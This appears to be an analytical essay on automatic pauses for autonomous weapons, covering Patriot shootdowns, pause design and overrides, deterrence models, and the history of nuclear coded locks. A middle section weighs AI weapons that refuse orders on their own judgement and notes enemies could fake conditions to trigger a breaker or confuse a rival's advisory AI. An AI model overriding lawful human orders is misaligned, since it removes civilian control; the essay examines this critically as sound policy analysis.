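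The Patriot battery's crew launched the missile themselves, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The British inquiry used "autonomous" to mean that the battery had poor links to its headquarters. The Patriot computer identified radar-homing missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered many types from around the world instead of being limited to those Iraq had, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The battery sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The inquiry thought the Tornado's equipment for replying had most likely lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler backup query.

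According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory review, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither source explains the difference. Either way, the crew had little time to question the computer, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short pause might therefore have saved the aircraft without anyone having to spot the mistake, but the same pause would have been dangerous against a real missile.

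US Central Command's investigation emphasised the failed equipment on the aircraft and found that the crew who shot it down had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including those rules.

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had both reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which acted on their reports (NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). Investigators found that soldiers had broken launch procedures, but their public summary didn't explain why both batteries had made the same mistake. If a single cause misled both, the second report added little evidence that the missile was real. A pause on offensive action wouldn't have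 prevented this shootdown, because the soldiers believed they were defending against a missile.

The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the developers never fully fixed this, and the crews' training didn't include the warnings. He blamed years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders more than the operators, who had largely done what the Army taught them.

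Both reviews recommended giving operators more control over firing decisions. The Army developed new software and tested a larger command post to replace a system in which two people ran the engagement from a van. In the tests, which ended in 2006, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often, and Hawley found that their training had again fallen short. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking each aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and having a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

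Similar faults appeared two decades later, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on American F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024. The ship's data link had been dropping out, and its crew didn't clearly understand which identification functions were working, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. A breaker triggered by equipment faults could have restricted the ship's weapons. But the ship would have been less able to stop real missiles and might have needed another ship to cover it.

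These cases suggest that designers should write the self-defence exception more carefully than the rest of the pause. They could require a second check of the target whenever the system has enough time, or confirmation from a sensor that doesn't share the first one's faults. Each requirement would protect more friendly aircraft but let a few more missiles through.

### How long to wait and who ends it

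A pause should last long enough for something useful to happen. In the 2010 Flash Crash, a five-second pause gave trading programs enough time to submit new orders. An official advisory committee later said the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A military pause might need only seconds to let a computer track a target a little longer, but many minutes to let officers compare reports or telephone the other side.

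A single pause length is therefore unlikely to suit every weapon. A ship's defensive guns could pause for two seconds and a cross-border strike for an hour. Delaying the strike would usually do little harm unless the target could move, but an hour without the guns could be fatal.

If a clock ends the pause, the force regains its authority even if an attack has destroyed its headquarters, which serves the "always" side. But the machines may then resume the exchange that caused the pause, as sellers did in Shanghai. If a person has to end the pause, they can first find out what happened, but the force stays paused if they are dead or out of reach. Designers could combine the two by letting a clock restore defensive fire and requiring a human order to restore attacks.

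Whoever gives that order needs information that the breaker didn't have. A commander outside the fighting might get it from separate sensors or a line to the other side, but would take longer. The local commander will also want to be able to override the pause. If he can do so freely, the breaker does little more than warn him, but if he can't, he may lose his unit because of a false trip. Requiring a second officer's agreement would make the override slower and harder to abuse.

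Loss of contact makes an automatic pause harder to design. If headquarters trips the breaker by radio, a jammed drone won't receive the signal and will go on fighting. Headquarters could instead send a constant "carry on" signal, with each drone pausing when the signal stops, but an enemy could then pause the whole force by jamming it. Putting a separate breaker in every drone removes the need for a signal, but each drone would act on its own limited information, and some would pause while others nearby kept firing.

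A middle course is to let a drone's authority to attack expire. After losing contact, it could keep fighting in an approved area for, say, 20 minutes and then restrict itself to self-defence. An enemy would have to jam it for 20 minutes to take it out of the attack, but a drone caught in a mistaken exchange could also go on attacking for up to that long. Commanders could adjust the period to the danger, shortening it to favour "never" or lengthening it to favour "always". They might choose a few seconds on a tense border in peacetime and an hour during a war.

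### Pausing on a rule or refusing an order

A preset pause checks for a condition that people wrote down beforehand, and it applies to every order of a certain kind while the condition lasts. It does not require a machine to judge whether an order is wise. Some people imagine a different safeguard, an autonomous weapon that examines each order and refuses the ones it judges unlawful or mistaken.

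Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to distrust an alarm that showed only five missiles suggests why refusal might be attractive. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. It could not have considered whether a new satellite system was reliable, or understood how many people would die if it was wrong. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that large language models might do better, because developers can train them to be cautious and they seem able to reason about why an attack might involve only five missiles.

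A machine that could reason this well might catch errors that no designer had foreseen. It would also be a new kind of negative control. Unlike a lock or a sealed code, it would test the content of an order, and it could overrule an elected leader who was entitled to give it. That power conflicts with both "always" and civilian control, the third demand in Feaver and Geers's trilemma.

Refusal is also harder to predict than a preset rule. A commander can read a preset rule, test it and work out in advance when his drones will stop. He can test a weapon that can refuse orders only on sample orders, and a software update might change which ones it refuses. An enemy who knew what made it refuse could fake those conditions, for example by broadcasting false signs that civilians were near a target. An enemy can exploit a preset rule too, but engineers can find the weakness by reading the rule.

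Designers could have a drone pause, instead of refusing, when it flags an order as possibly wrong. The drone would report its reasons, and a human would confirm or cancel the order. A mistaken flag would then delay the mission but not end it, and people would keep their authority. This works only while the drone can reach someone. Its designers must decide in advance whether it fires or holds when it can't.

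## Does an automatic pause make a deterrent threat less believable?

An automatic pause can make a deterrent threat less believable, but how much depends on the threatened response and how soon it must come. A force that can retaliate hours after an attack loses little by pausing for a few minutes, but a missile defence with seconds to act could lose most of its value unless the pause leaves it free to fire.

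The argument against a pause has three premises:

1. A threat deters a rival only if the rival expects a response that would make attacking a bad bargain.
2. A pause that the rival knows about makes the response less likely, or delays it.
3. A rival that can set off the pause, or predict it, can attack while it lasts.

If all three premises hold, a safeguard against accidental war makes deliberate war more likely. Each is true of some forces and much less true of others.

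### How likely does the response have to be?

On the usual view, retaliation has to be certain to be credible. Schelling (1980), an economist whose ideas shaped Cold War nuclear strategy, showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that an uncertain threat can be enough. Suppose a rival gets 0 from leaving things as they are, gains 1 from an attack that goes unanswered, and loses X if the response comes. If it expects the response with probability π, an attack is worth (1 − π) − πX to it on average. That is less than zero, so the rival does better to stay put, when:

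π > 1 / (1 + X)

If a rival would lose 50 times as much from a response as it hoped to gain by attacking, a chance of response just above 2 per cent is enough to deter it. A pause that cut the chance from 90 to 60 per cent would not change its decision. But if the rival would lose only as much as it could gain, the chance has to be above 50 per cent, so a pause that lowered the chance from 60 to 45 per cent would make the attack worthwhile.

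A state rarely knows X, because it can't see how much its rival wants the prize. Schelling compared the problem to deterring burglars. If some burglars steal for money and the rest steal for fun, a small change in the chance of arrest may affect neither group. But if their motives vary more smoothly, each drop in that chance leads a few more of them to steal. A pause therefore probably weakens deterrence against some rivals, even when the average rival would ignore it. Leaders who are losing a war are especially hard to deter, because the status quo is already bad for them.

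The threshold matters most when a threat was already doubtful, as when a state promises to use nuclear weapons to defend an ally. President Charles de Gaulle of France questioned whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, as the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz recall in *Out of the Loop* (2025). If a rival put the chance of an American nuclear response at 3 per cent, and 2 per cent was enough to deter it, a pause that halved the chance would remove the deterrent. The same pause would hardly affect the United States' ability to deter an attack on itself by threatening to retaliate.

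### Punishment can often wait

Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt an attacker after an attack. Nuclear states usually rely on a second-strike force for this, which can survive an attack and then retaliate.

Suppose a state has missile submarines at sea, and a rival has a 1 per cent chance per day of finding and sinking any given one. A six-hour pause after an attack gives the rival about a 0.25 per cent chance of sinking that submarine before it can fire. If the rival would otherwise put the chance of retaliation at 50 per cent, the pause lowers that estimate to about 49.9 per cent. With X at 50, this is still about 25 times the 2 per cent that deterrence requires.

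The rival may have more hope that the victim's leaders will change their minds during those six hours. It could offer a ceasefire, or threaten to destroy the cities it has so far spared. Leaders who would have retaliated in the first half hour might then decide that revenge was pointless. Suppose the rival thinks this brings the chance of retaliation down to 20 per cent. The threat still works, but only because nuclear retaliation would do so much damage. X is much smaller for a threat to bomb a rival's ports in return for a blockade, so the same doubt about retaliation could make that threat fail.

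Waiting can also make a threat to retaliate more believable. If it isn't clear who attacked, striking back within minutes may sound reckless, and a government may seem more likely to carry out a threat to act once it knows the culprit.

All this depends on the force surviving the pause. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is sceptical that AI could undermine that assumption. Drones might watch truck-mounted missile launchers, but an attacker would have to track many launchers at once across a large country, while their crews tried to hide them, and hit them before they moved. Sensors might detect submarines passing through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but underwater drones have little power to spare and communicating under water is difficult.

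If Horowitz is wrong, pauses would endanger even submarines. If each boat had a 10 per cent chance of being lost every hour, only about 53 per cent would survive a six-hour pause. Designers could reduce the danger by pausing only the authority to fire, so that submarines and trucks could keep moving.

### Defence often can't

Deterrence by denial threatens to make an attack fail. The defender has to act before the attack succeeds, so there may be no time for a pause.

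Suppose a rival plans to fire 20 missiles at an air base and needs four hits to close the runway. The base's defences get two shots at each missile, and each shot independently has a 70 per cent chance of destroying it. A missile gets through only if both shots miss, which happens 9 per cent of the time. The rival therefore has about a 10 per cent chance of getting its four hits.

Now suppose a 20-second pause makes the defenders miss their first shot at every missile. Each missile then has a 30 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance that the attack closes the runway rises to about 89 per cent. Restoring full defences 20 seconds later wouldn't reopen the runway, so a rival who would have expected to fail now has good reason to expect success.

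The state can still threaten punishment, so it hasn't lost all deterrence. But states often want denial because their threats of punishment are doubtful. Estonia's allies might not risk nuclear war over a damaged runway, but nobody doubts that a crew under missile attack would want to shoot the missiles down.

Some kinds of denial are slower, so the defender may be able to recover from a pause. A drone force holding a river crossing might lose the far bank during a ten-minute pause and retake it within the hour, with some losses. The pause would help an attacker that only wants to capture a town before its rivals can react more than it would help one planning a long campaign.

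If the pause stops attacks on launch sites but leaves missile defence running, the rival's chance of closing the runway stays at about 10 per cent. However, such a pause would not prevent mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, like those fired by Patriots in 2003. For deterrence by denial, what the pause exempts probably matters more than how long it lasts.

### A pause that the enemy can cause

How much the air base loses also depends on whether the pause coincides with the attack. If h is the chance that it does, the rival's chance of success is about:

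10 per cent + h × 79 percentage points

If false trips disable the defences at random for one minute in 10,000, h is 0.0001 and the rival's chance rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If the rival can set off the pause one time in four, its chance rises to about 30 per cent, and if it can do so every time, to 89 per cent.

War games support the premise that a known weakness can tempt a rival. In 2023, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published a series of experiments in which military officers, officials and academics from around the world played war games. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, many players who had a way to exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Those percentages don't carry over to a short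 pause in a drone force, because a weakness in nuclear command is much more valuable to a rival.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports a 2023 crisis game that bears on how much to reveal. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They all acted for Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organisers had scripted Purple's moves in advance, from an initial crisis to limited strikes on Orange and finally conventional attacks on Green's airfields, satellites and early-warning radars.

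The players were split at random into two groups that differed only in whether they knew how capable Purple's AI was. The groups showed no statistically significant difference in how they handled the first crisis, which parts of Purple's military network they attacked, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the last round, though, the group that didn't know chose significantly stronger conventional attacks.

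Players in the informed group discussed attacking Purple's decision-making systems to slow the crisis down, including ways to confuse the AI that advised its leaders. Setting off a rival's breaker would be another way to do that. The game therefore gives a reason to keep a breaker's workings secret, since players who knew about the rival's AI thought about tricking it, but also a reason to disclose them, since players who didn't know hit harder.

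None of the game's options involved a pause, and 29 players are too few to rule out a moderate effect where none appeared. CSIS concluded that AI was as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but the design doesn't fully support that conclusion because both groups faced a rival with AI. CSIS recommends adding a version in which the rival has no AI, and recruiting more players and more non-Americans.

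Schelling described a similar problem with disclosure. To prove that it would fight for a disputed area, a state may have to station troops there, which shows the enemy where they are. A demonstration that convinced a rival that an automatic pause was real might also show the rival how to trigger it.

He also suggested a partial solution. A state fighting a limited war may want its enemy to know its limits, yet send out aircraft at random times within them. A state could similarly announce that its forces pause, and publish roughly when, but have each pause last a random time between 5 and 60 seconds. A rival could still cause a pause but would find it harder to time a salvo. If it had to stage a burst of fire to trigger the pause, it would also reveal its plan, particularly if the trigger automatically alerted nearby units that were still free to act.

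### Giving the choice back

A pause may also weaken a threat by leaving room for second thoughts. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The person making it can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he will forfeit if he backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Automating a threat is an attempt at the first, since the leader can't back down once the machine is running.

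Schwartz and Horowitz explain this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver can still steer. By this logic, a pause that a human can extend makes a threat less believable because it leaves the side making the threat a way to back down.

Schelling's other kind of threat "leaves something to chance". A leader raises the risk of a suicidal outcome instead of promising to cause it deliberately. In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver doesn't want to crash, but at that speed he might. If the hitchhiker knew that the car had a reliable speed limiter, he would have little reason to obey. A breaker that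 reliably stopped runaway escalation would likewise weaken a government's threat if it relied on the danger of escalation.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested part of this argument in three surveys. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, which Britain has promised to defend as a NATO ally. Everyone first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin to stay out, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin kept control of the decision to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO attack.

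The first survey, in September 2023, sampled 800 members of the British public. Those who read the automated version put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. About 20 per cent of the group who read the automated version strongly opposed using the missiles or aircraft, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group.

The original wording said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024, because a real system might well include an override. They also removed the matching sentence about Putin from the other version. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

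This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a pause. It fits the idea that a threat is somewhat weaker when a human might still step in. But nobody in the survey read about an override or a pause, and the weaker result could be due to chance.

The third survey, in October 2024, covered 117 members of the British Parliament and used the second survey's wording. Each MP read both versions, in random order. They thought the automated threat was only slightly more likely to end in a nuclear strike (39.1 per cent, against 38.5 per cent for the non-automated threat). Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Russia's red line when the threat was automated.

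Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because the technology was new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Or they may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from a machine. If the first explanation is right, a pause that let people negotiate could weaken an automated threat without changing anyone's estimate of the odds.

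Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for War on the Rocks, call changes of 9 to 13 percentage points meaningful but modest, and note that many respondents didn't change their minds. The surveys also stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its rivals of that, which would be hard because it would have a motive to bluff and would be unlikely to show them the source code, in which they might find a weakness.

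It is hard to prove that a deterrent is automated, which weakens the case against a pause. If rivals already suspect that a leader has kept a way to stop his machines, a real pause makes his threat only a little less believable. A secret pause might not make it any less believable, but it also couldn't reassure anyone.

Some threats are believable even when leaders are free not to carry them out. A leader who has lost one city might hesitate to start a nuclear exchange, so a rival may doubt that he would. The rival has much less reason to doubt that he would shoot down a missile heading for another city. A pause therefore weakens a threat of punishment mainly by giving leaders time to change their minds, but it weakens a threat of denial by using up seconds needed to stop the attack.

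The surveys also tested a threat made by an invader, Russia. If a pause made that threat less believable, only Russia would be worse off, while Estonia and its allies would benefit.

### A force that rivals trust not to misfire

The main counter-argument is that a force that rarely fires by mistake can safely be kept at higher readiness, and rivals fear it less. Schelling's example is a watchdog. A dog fierce enough to deter burglars may also bite passers-by, and an owner who worries about that may decide not to keep it.

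Schelling put this into the same model as before. Let Y be what the threatening state would lose by carrying out its threat, measured against a gain of 1 if the threat works. Let a be the ratio between the risk of carrying it out by accident and the chance of carrying it out on purpose after an attack. The threat is worth making only if:

1 / (a(1 + Y)) > π > 1 / (1 + X)

The rival isn't frightened enough below the lower limit, and the risk of an accident outweighs the benefit above the upper one. Suppose X and Y are both 50, as they might be if war would ruin both countries. If an accident is as likely as a deliberate response (a = 1), both limits are about 2 per cent and no threat is worth making. If a pause reduces a to 0.1, the upper limit rises to about 20 per cent, and the state can keep its forces readier than it would otherwise dare.

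Strategic Air Command's turn-back rule let the command launch bombers on a doubtful warning without committing them to an attack.

The gain depends on the breaker stopping a larger share of mistakes than of genuine responses. A breaker that blocks nine in ten of both makes the threat ten times weaker and leaves the ratio a unchanged, because it is no better at telling genuine responses from mistakes.

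Rivals may also respond to how safe the force seems. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, stresses that a deterrent threat has to reassure the rival that it won't be punished if it complies. Autonomy and speed may make the punishment more believable, but they undermine the reassurance if nobody can stop the punishment once it has started. Doubt about whether anyone can stop it may also undermine the reassurance, because a country that expects to be hit by accident gains less by complying.

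Fear can also feed on itself. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational opponents could talk themselves into war this way, each fearing what the other feared. As a simple illustration, suppose each side has a 1 per cent chance of attacking for its own reasons, plus a fraction k of whatever chance it gives the other side of attacking. If both estimate the other correctly, then:

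chance of attack by each side = 1 per cent / (1 − k)

With k at 0.8, the chance is 5 per cent. If pauses on both sides made each country less inclined to strike first out of fear, and k fell to 0.5, the chance would be 2 per cent. The pauses could then leave both countries safer, even if each was slightly less sure that the other would retaliate.

The surveys give this only limited support. In the first one, respondents put the chance of an accidental Russian strike more than 13 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. Among MPs, the difference was under two points and not statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident could also help the side making the threat by persuading its target to give in. They didn't ask whether respondents would rather strike first, as the reciprocal-fear argument assumes.

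A rival can see missiles on alert and drones massing near a border, but it can't see the software that would pause them. If a state keeps its forces readier because it trusts its own breaker, its rival may notice only the readiness. A breaker also does nothing to reassure a rival that expects a deliberate attack, because it addresses only the fear of an accident.

### Who can afford to pause

Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks how much risk nuclear states take with AI will depend largely on their confidence in their second-strike forces. States that trust their forces to survive a first strike have little reason to accept dangerous automation, while those that fear losing them, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted. He presents this as a prediction from theory, since nobody yet has the evidence to say how AI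 affects the risk of nuclear war.

Horowitz doesn't discuss automatic pauses, but his argument implies that the states that could most easily accept a pause are the least likely to build the automated forces that need one. A state that automates because it thinks it has no time will see a pause as losing the time it was trying to save.

He also gives reasons for expecting less automation than pessimists fear. Leaders dislike tying their hands, which makes it less likely that many would give up control to make a threat believable. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they test them. AI might also detect a missile launch sooner, giving leaders more time to think. But he worries that faster conventional war could push states towards launching on warning or delegating launch authority in advance, and that people tend to trust a new technology too much before they have learned its limits.

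Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin viewed automation much more favourably in a 2019 article for War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles left so little time to respond that the United States might need an automated system of its own to guarantee retaliation. By their reasoning, a pause in that system could again leave too little time to retaliate.

Their argument is strongest where an attack could destroy both the leaders and every means of sending an order, and weaker for a country whose submarines could still retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz would strengthen second-strike forces instead, which would reduce the temptation to automate. Stronger forces would also make a pause less risky, but they would not help a missile defence that has only seconds to react.

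The comparison below assumes that a pause stops all fire from the force. The ratings are judgements based on the arguments above, because no experiment has compared these forces with and without a pause.

| Force | Time available to respond | Cost of a pause | Likely effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines at sea | Hours or days | Low while they stay hidden and orders can reach them | Small for retaliation after an attack on the homeland, larger for a doubtful promise to an ally |
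| Truck-mounted nuclear missiles | Hours, if they can keep moving | Low to moderate, rising if a rival can track them | Small to moderate |
| Nuclear missiles in silos | Less than 30 minutes if the silos are targets | High if the pause outlasts the incoming missiles' flight | Large for a state with no other survivable weapons, small for one with submarines |
| Automated nuclear retaliation | Minutes to hours, depending on whether the command system survives | Low if leaders or successors can still give orders, high if they can't | Moderate, because a human might choose not to retaliate |
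| Long-range conventional strikes, as punishment | Hours or days | Low for fixed targets, higher for moving ones | Small to moderate, because leaders may lose the will to strike |
| Drones defending a front or border | Minutes to hours | Moderate, and high if lost ground is hard to retake | Moderate, and large against a rival seeking a quick seizure |
| Missile defence of a ship or base | Seconds to a few minutes | Very high | Large if a rival can cause the pause, very small if pauses are rare and random |

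## Why did nuclear states accept restraints that no treaty required?

National leaders feared losing control of their nuclear weapons, and the restraints their states accepted mostly strengthened that control. No treaty has required a state to put coded locks on its warheads. Armed forces tended to resist restraints they thought might stop them from responding to an attack, although money and trust in officers also affected what each state did.

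### American weapons on allied bases

By the early 1960s the United States had nuclear weapons at bases across Western Europe, some of them assigned to aircraft that allied pilots would fly. American law required the United States to keep possession of them, and Congress's atomic energy committee asked whether the country had legally "lost possession" of those on allied fighter-bombers. In August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy asked for urgent work on controlling nuclear weapons in NATO, according to documents in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. He hoped that coded locks, or PALs, would be ready in time to make a difference in Berlin.

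Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, also had some leverage over the armed forces. As the National Security Archive notes, they stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for PALs were under way. Commanders who wanted more weapons near the front therefore had a reason to accept locks on them.

Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

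1. stopping one deranged person from using a weapon;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements for American control;
3. preventing American or allied forces from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle;
4. making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought existing precautions met the first aim at least in part. The fourth aim could not be met until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He expected the available locks to give strong protection against a deranged individual and to deter soldiers from acting without orders.

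The cheapest of Wiesner's five options covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert. It would cost $2.9 million and take until June 1963. Kennedy chose the widest, at $23.4 million, which Wiesner expected to take until August 1964. It covered American as well as allied forces, including aircraft on carriers in European waters. It left out the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire, because nobody had a suitable lock for it.

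The armed services, already worried about faulty locks, also feared losing some of their independence. Wiesner thought the locks were simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable. He conceded that a weapon wouldn't work if its combination never arrived, but any force under central control already needed a way to receive the order to fire, and the combination could be sent the same way.

He also offered commanders a way to restore the readiness the force had before the locks. If circumstances demanded it, headquarters could release the combination to the American officer guarding the weapon. This made the plan much easier to accept, but it also meant the protection could disappear in the kind of crisis that had made Kennedy want it.

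### Which American forces waited

The government moved quickly to put locks on nuclear weapons in Europe, and in March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme ahead of almost everything else. But Kennedy's order did not cover missiles in the United States. That August, in the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman force until they had a feasibility report.

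Progress then slowed. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some short-range weapons still had no PALs, and fitting the rest took another two years. The navy came last, in 1996 or 1997. Stealing a missile from a submerged submarine would have been very hard, so the worry that had driven the European programme hardly applied at sea. Locks also posed a greater risk to the "always" requirement there, since a captain who missed the message containing the code could not have fired.

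Cost explains little of the order in which weapons got locks. Wiesner told Kennedy that locking the weapons in Europe would cost little enough for him to decide on policy grounds alone. Locks went first to the weapons most exposed to an ally or an intruder, and later to those the services most counted on for retaliation against the Soviet Union.

### The Minuteman codes

Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, believed he had also secured the Minuteman missiles with locks. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described telling him that January that Strategic Air Command (SAC) had used eight zeros as the unlock code. McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" and asked who had authorised it.

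Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the Air Force denied to Congress that such a code had been used to "enable" a Minuteman, meaning to prepare it to accept a launch command.

Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition shows a panel with eight small wheels, all set to zero, and lists zero as their normal setting. Its launch checklist included a step for a crew member to turn a switch beside the wheels, but no step for entering a code. In the 1978 edition, the crew had to enter an unlock code before turning the switch.

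Blair also quoted SAC's official history for 1977, which describes a programme to end each launch centre's ability to fire independently "by removing the launch enable code" from the centre. Crews would then receive the code only in a message authorising a launch.

This is good evidence for Blair's main point, that before 1977 the crews had whatever they needed to unlock the missiles. It is slightly weaker evidence that the zeros were the code itself. According to the manual, turning the switch released a "secure code" to another panel, so the Air Force might have regarded the zeros as a setting and the code as something stored in the equipment. The Air Force's denial would then be literally true, but the safeguard would have been just as weak, because a crew could still release the code by turning a switch.

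Blair's explanation is that SAC worried far less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock getting in the way of a wartime order. SAC put great value on speed, and he recalled in a National Park Service interview that a crew could receive an order, decode it, fetch the keys and fire in 60 seconds. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, also found that the demand for usable weapons overrode concern for their safety throughout the arsenal.

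Yet SAC did accept a real lock in 1977, partly to save money. Blair had pressed for the change since leaving the Air Force in 1974, first in letters and then through members of Congress, and in 1977 he published an article on the risk that terrorists might seize a launch centre. But the official history links the lock to a plan to let one officer sleep while on duty. SAC wanted fewer crews, and each would have to serve more often and would need the rest. With only one officer awake, the two-person rule no longer protected the missiles, so SAC needed a technical substitute. Blair says that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years.

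SAC accepted some kinds of delay. The 1962 Minuteman manual covered a fault that left a missile about halfway to launching, so that one more error could start the countdown. It told crews to run a calibration, which would block an accidental launch for about two hours and forty minutes. If the fault persisted, according to Blair, a security team would park a truck on the silo's lid and hope that the truck fell in and crushed the missile as the lid opened. The local crew controlled these measures, which held back only the faulty missile, whereas a code held elsewhere could have held back the whole force.

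Crews today depend on the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command for the codes needed to enable and launch the missiles, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

### Why other states chose differently

Britain chose not to put coded locks on its submarines, which left the prime minister with less control. The Royal Navy considered it an insult to suggest that its officers might disobey orders, and governments accepted that view. Britain also had a practical reason to rely on its captains. A few warheads could have destroyed London and killed everyone authorized to send a code, and submarines with locks would then have been unable to fire their missiles.

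Soviet leaders preferred to keep control in Moscow. The best public evidence comes from the break-up of the Soviet Union, which left Ukraine with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory but without the means to use it, because Russia controlled the locks and the command system. Ukraine might eventually have bypassed the locks, but it agreed in 1994 to give the weapons up. It is much less certain when each Soviet force received its locks.

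By most accounts, India kept its warheads apart from its missiles for many years, with civilian agencies holding some of the parts. Storing a weapon in pieces protects against theft and unauthorised use without requiring an advanced lock, but assembling it takes time. India can't keep warheads and missiles apart on a submarine at sea, so its newer forces need some other safeguard.

Pakistan's army runs its nuclear programme, and the country is believed to have developed its own coded locks. American officials have described its weapons as well secured, but outsiders can't inspect the locks or find out who would hold the codes in a war. The United States considered offering its own lock technology but decided that the law forbade it. Pakistani officials also feared that an American device might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. By 2007 the United States had instead spent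 about $100 million on training the arsenal's guards and on equipment such as helicopters and night-vision gear.

Feaver expected a state to delegate authority to officers if it feared losing its weapons or leaders in a sudden attack, or if its civilians controlled the armed forces firmly enough to trust officers with that authority. In a 2015 paper on India and Pakistan, Arceneaux found little support for either idea. Measures of threat and vulnerability either hardly differed between the two countries or predicted their arrangements poorly. Civilian control had the opposite effect from the one Feaver expected. Where the military intervened in politics, as in Pakistan, it was able to build procedures that favoured a quick response.

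Two countries are too few to settle the matter, especially two that share a border and a history of wars. Britain fits Feaver's reasoning much better, since its civilian leaders faced no threat from the navy and gave it wide discretion. Trust between civilians and officers can thus lead to different results, because some leaders take it as a reason to delegate while others simply have the power to refuse. The United States also had firm civilian control, yet its leaders insisted on locks in Europe and failed to notice that they had no effective ones in Minuteman launch centres.

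Vulnerability also explains only some of the cases. It helps explain why Britain avoided codes that might never arrive. But the Soviet Union, which also feared a strike on its leaders, kept tight control in peacetime and built Perimeter to pass on a launch order after such a strike. A state with enough money can build a second way to send orders instead of loosening control of its weapons.

### Telling a rival about the locks

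Locks on American weapons could not prevent an unauthorised Soviet launch, so the United States also had an interest in the Soviet Union locking its own weapons. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described American safeguards in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to take similar precautions. The United States asked for nothing in return and went ahead with its own locks without waiting for a reply.

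McNaughton could reveal that the locks existed without making them easier to defeat. A thief would still have needed the code or a way round the mechanism, and knowing about the lock would not have let a Soviet officer interfere with an American bomb from a distance. Disclosing a destruct device, by contrast, would have given an enemy a reason to steal the signal that triggered it.

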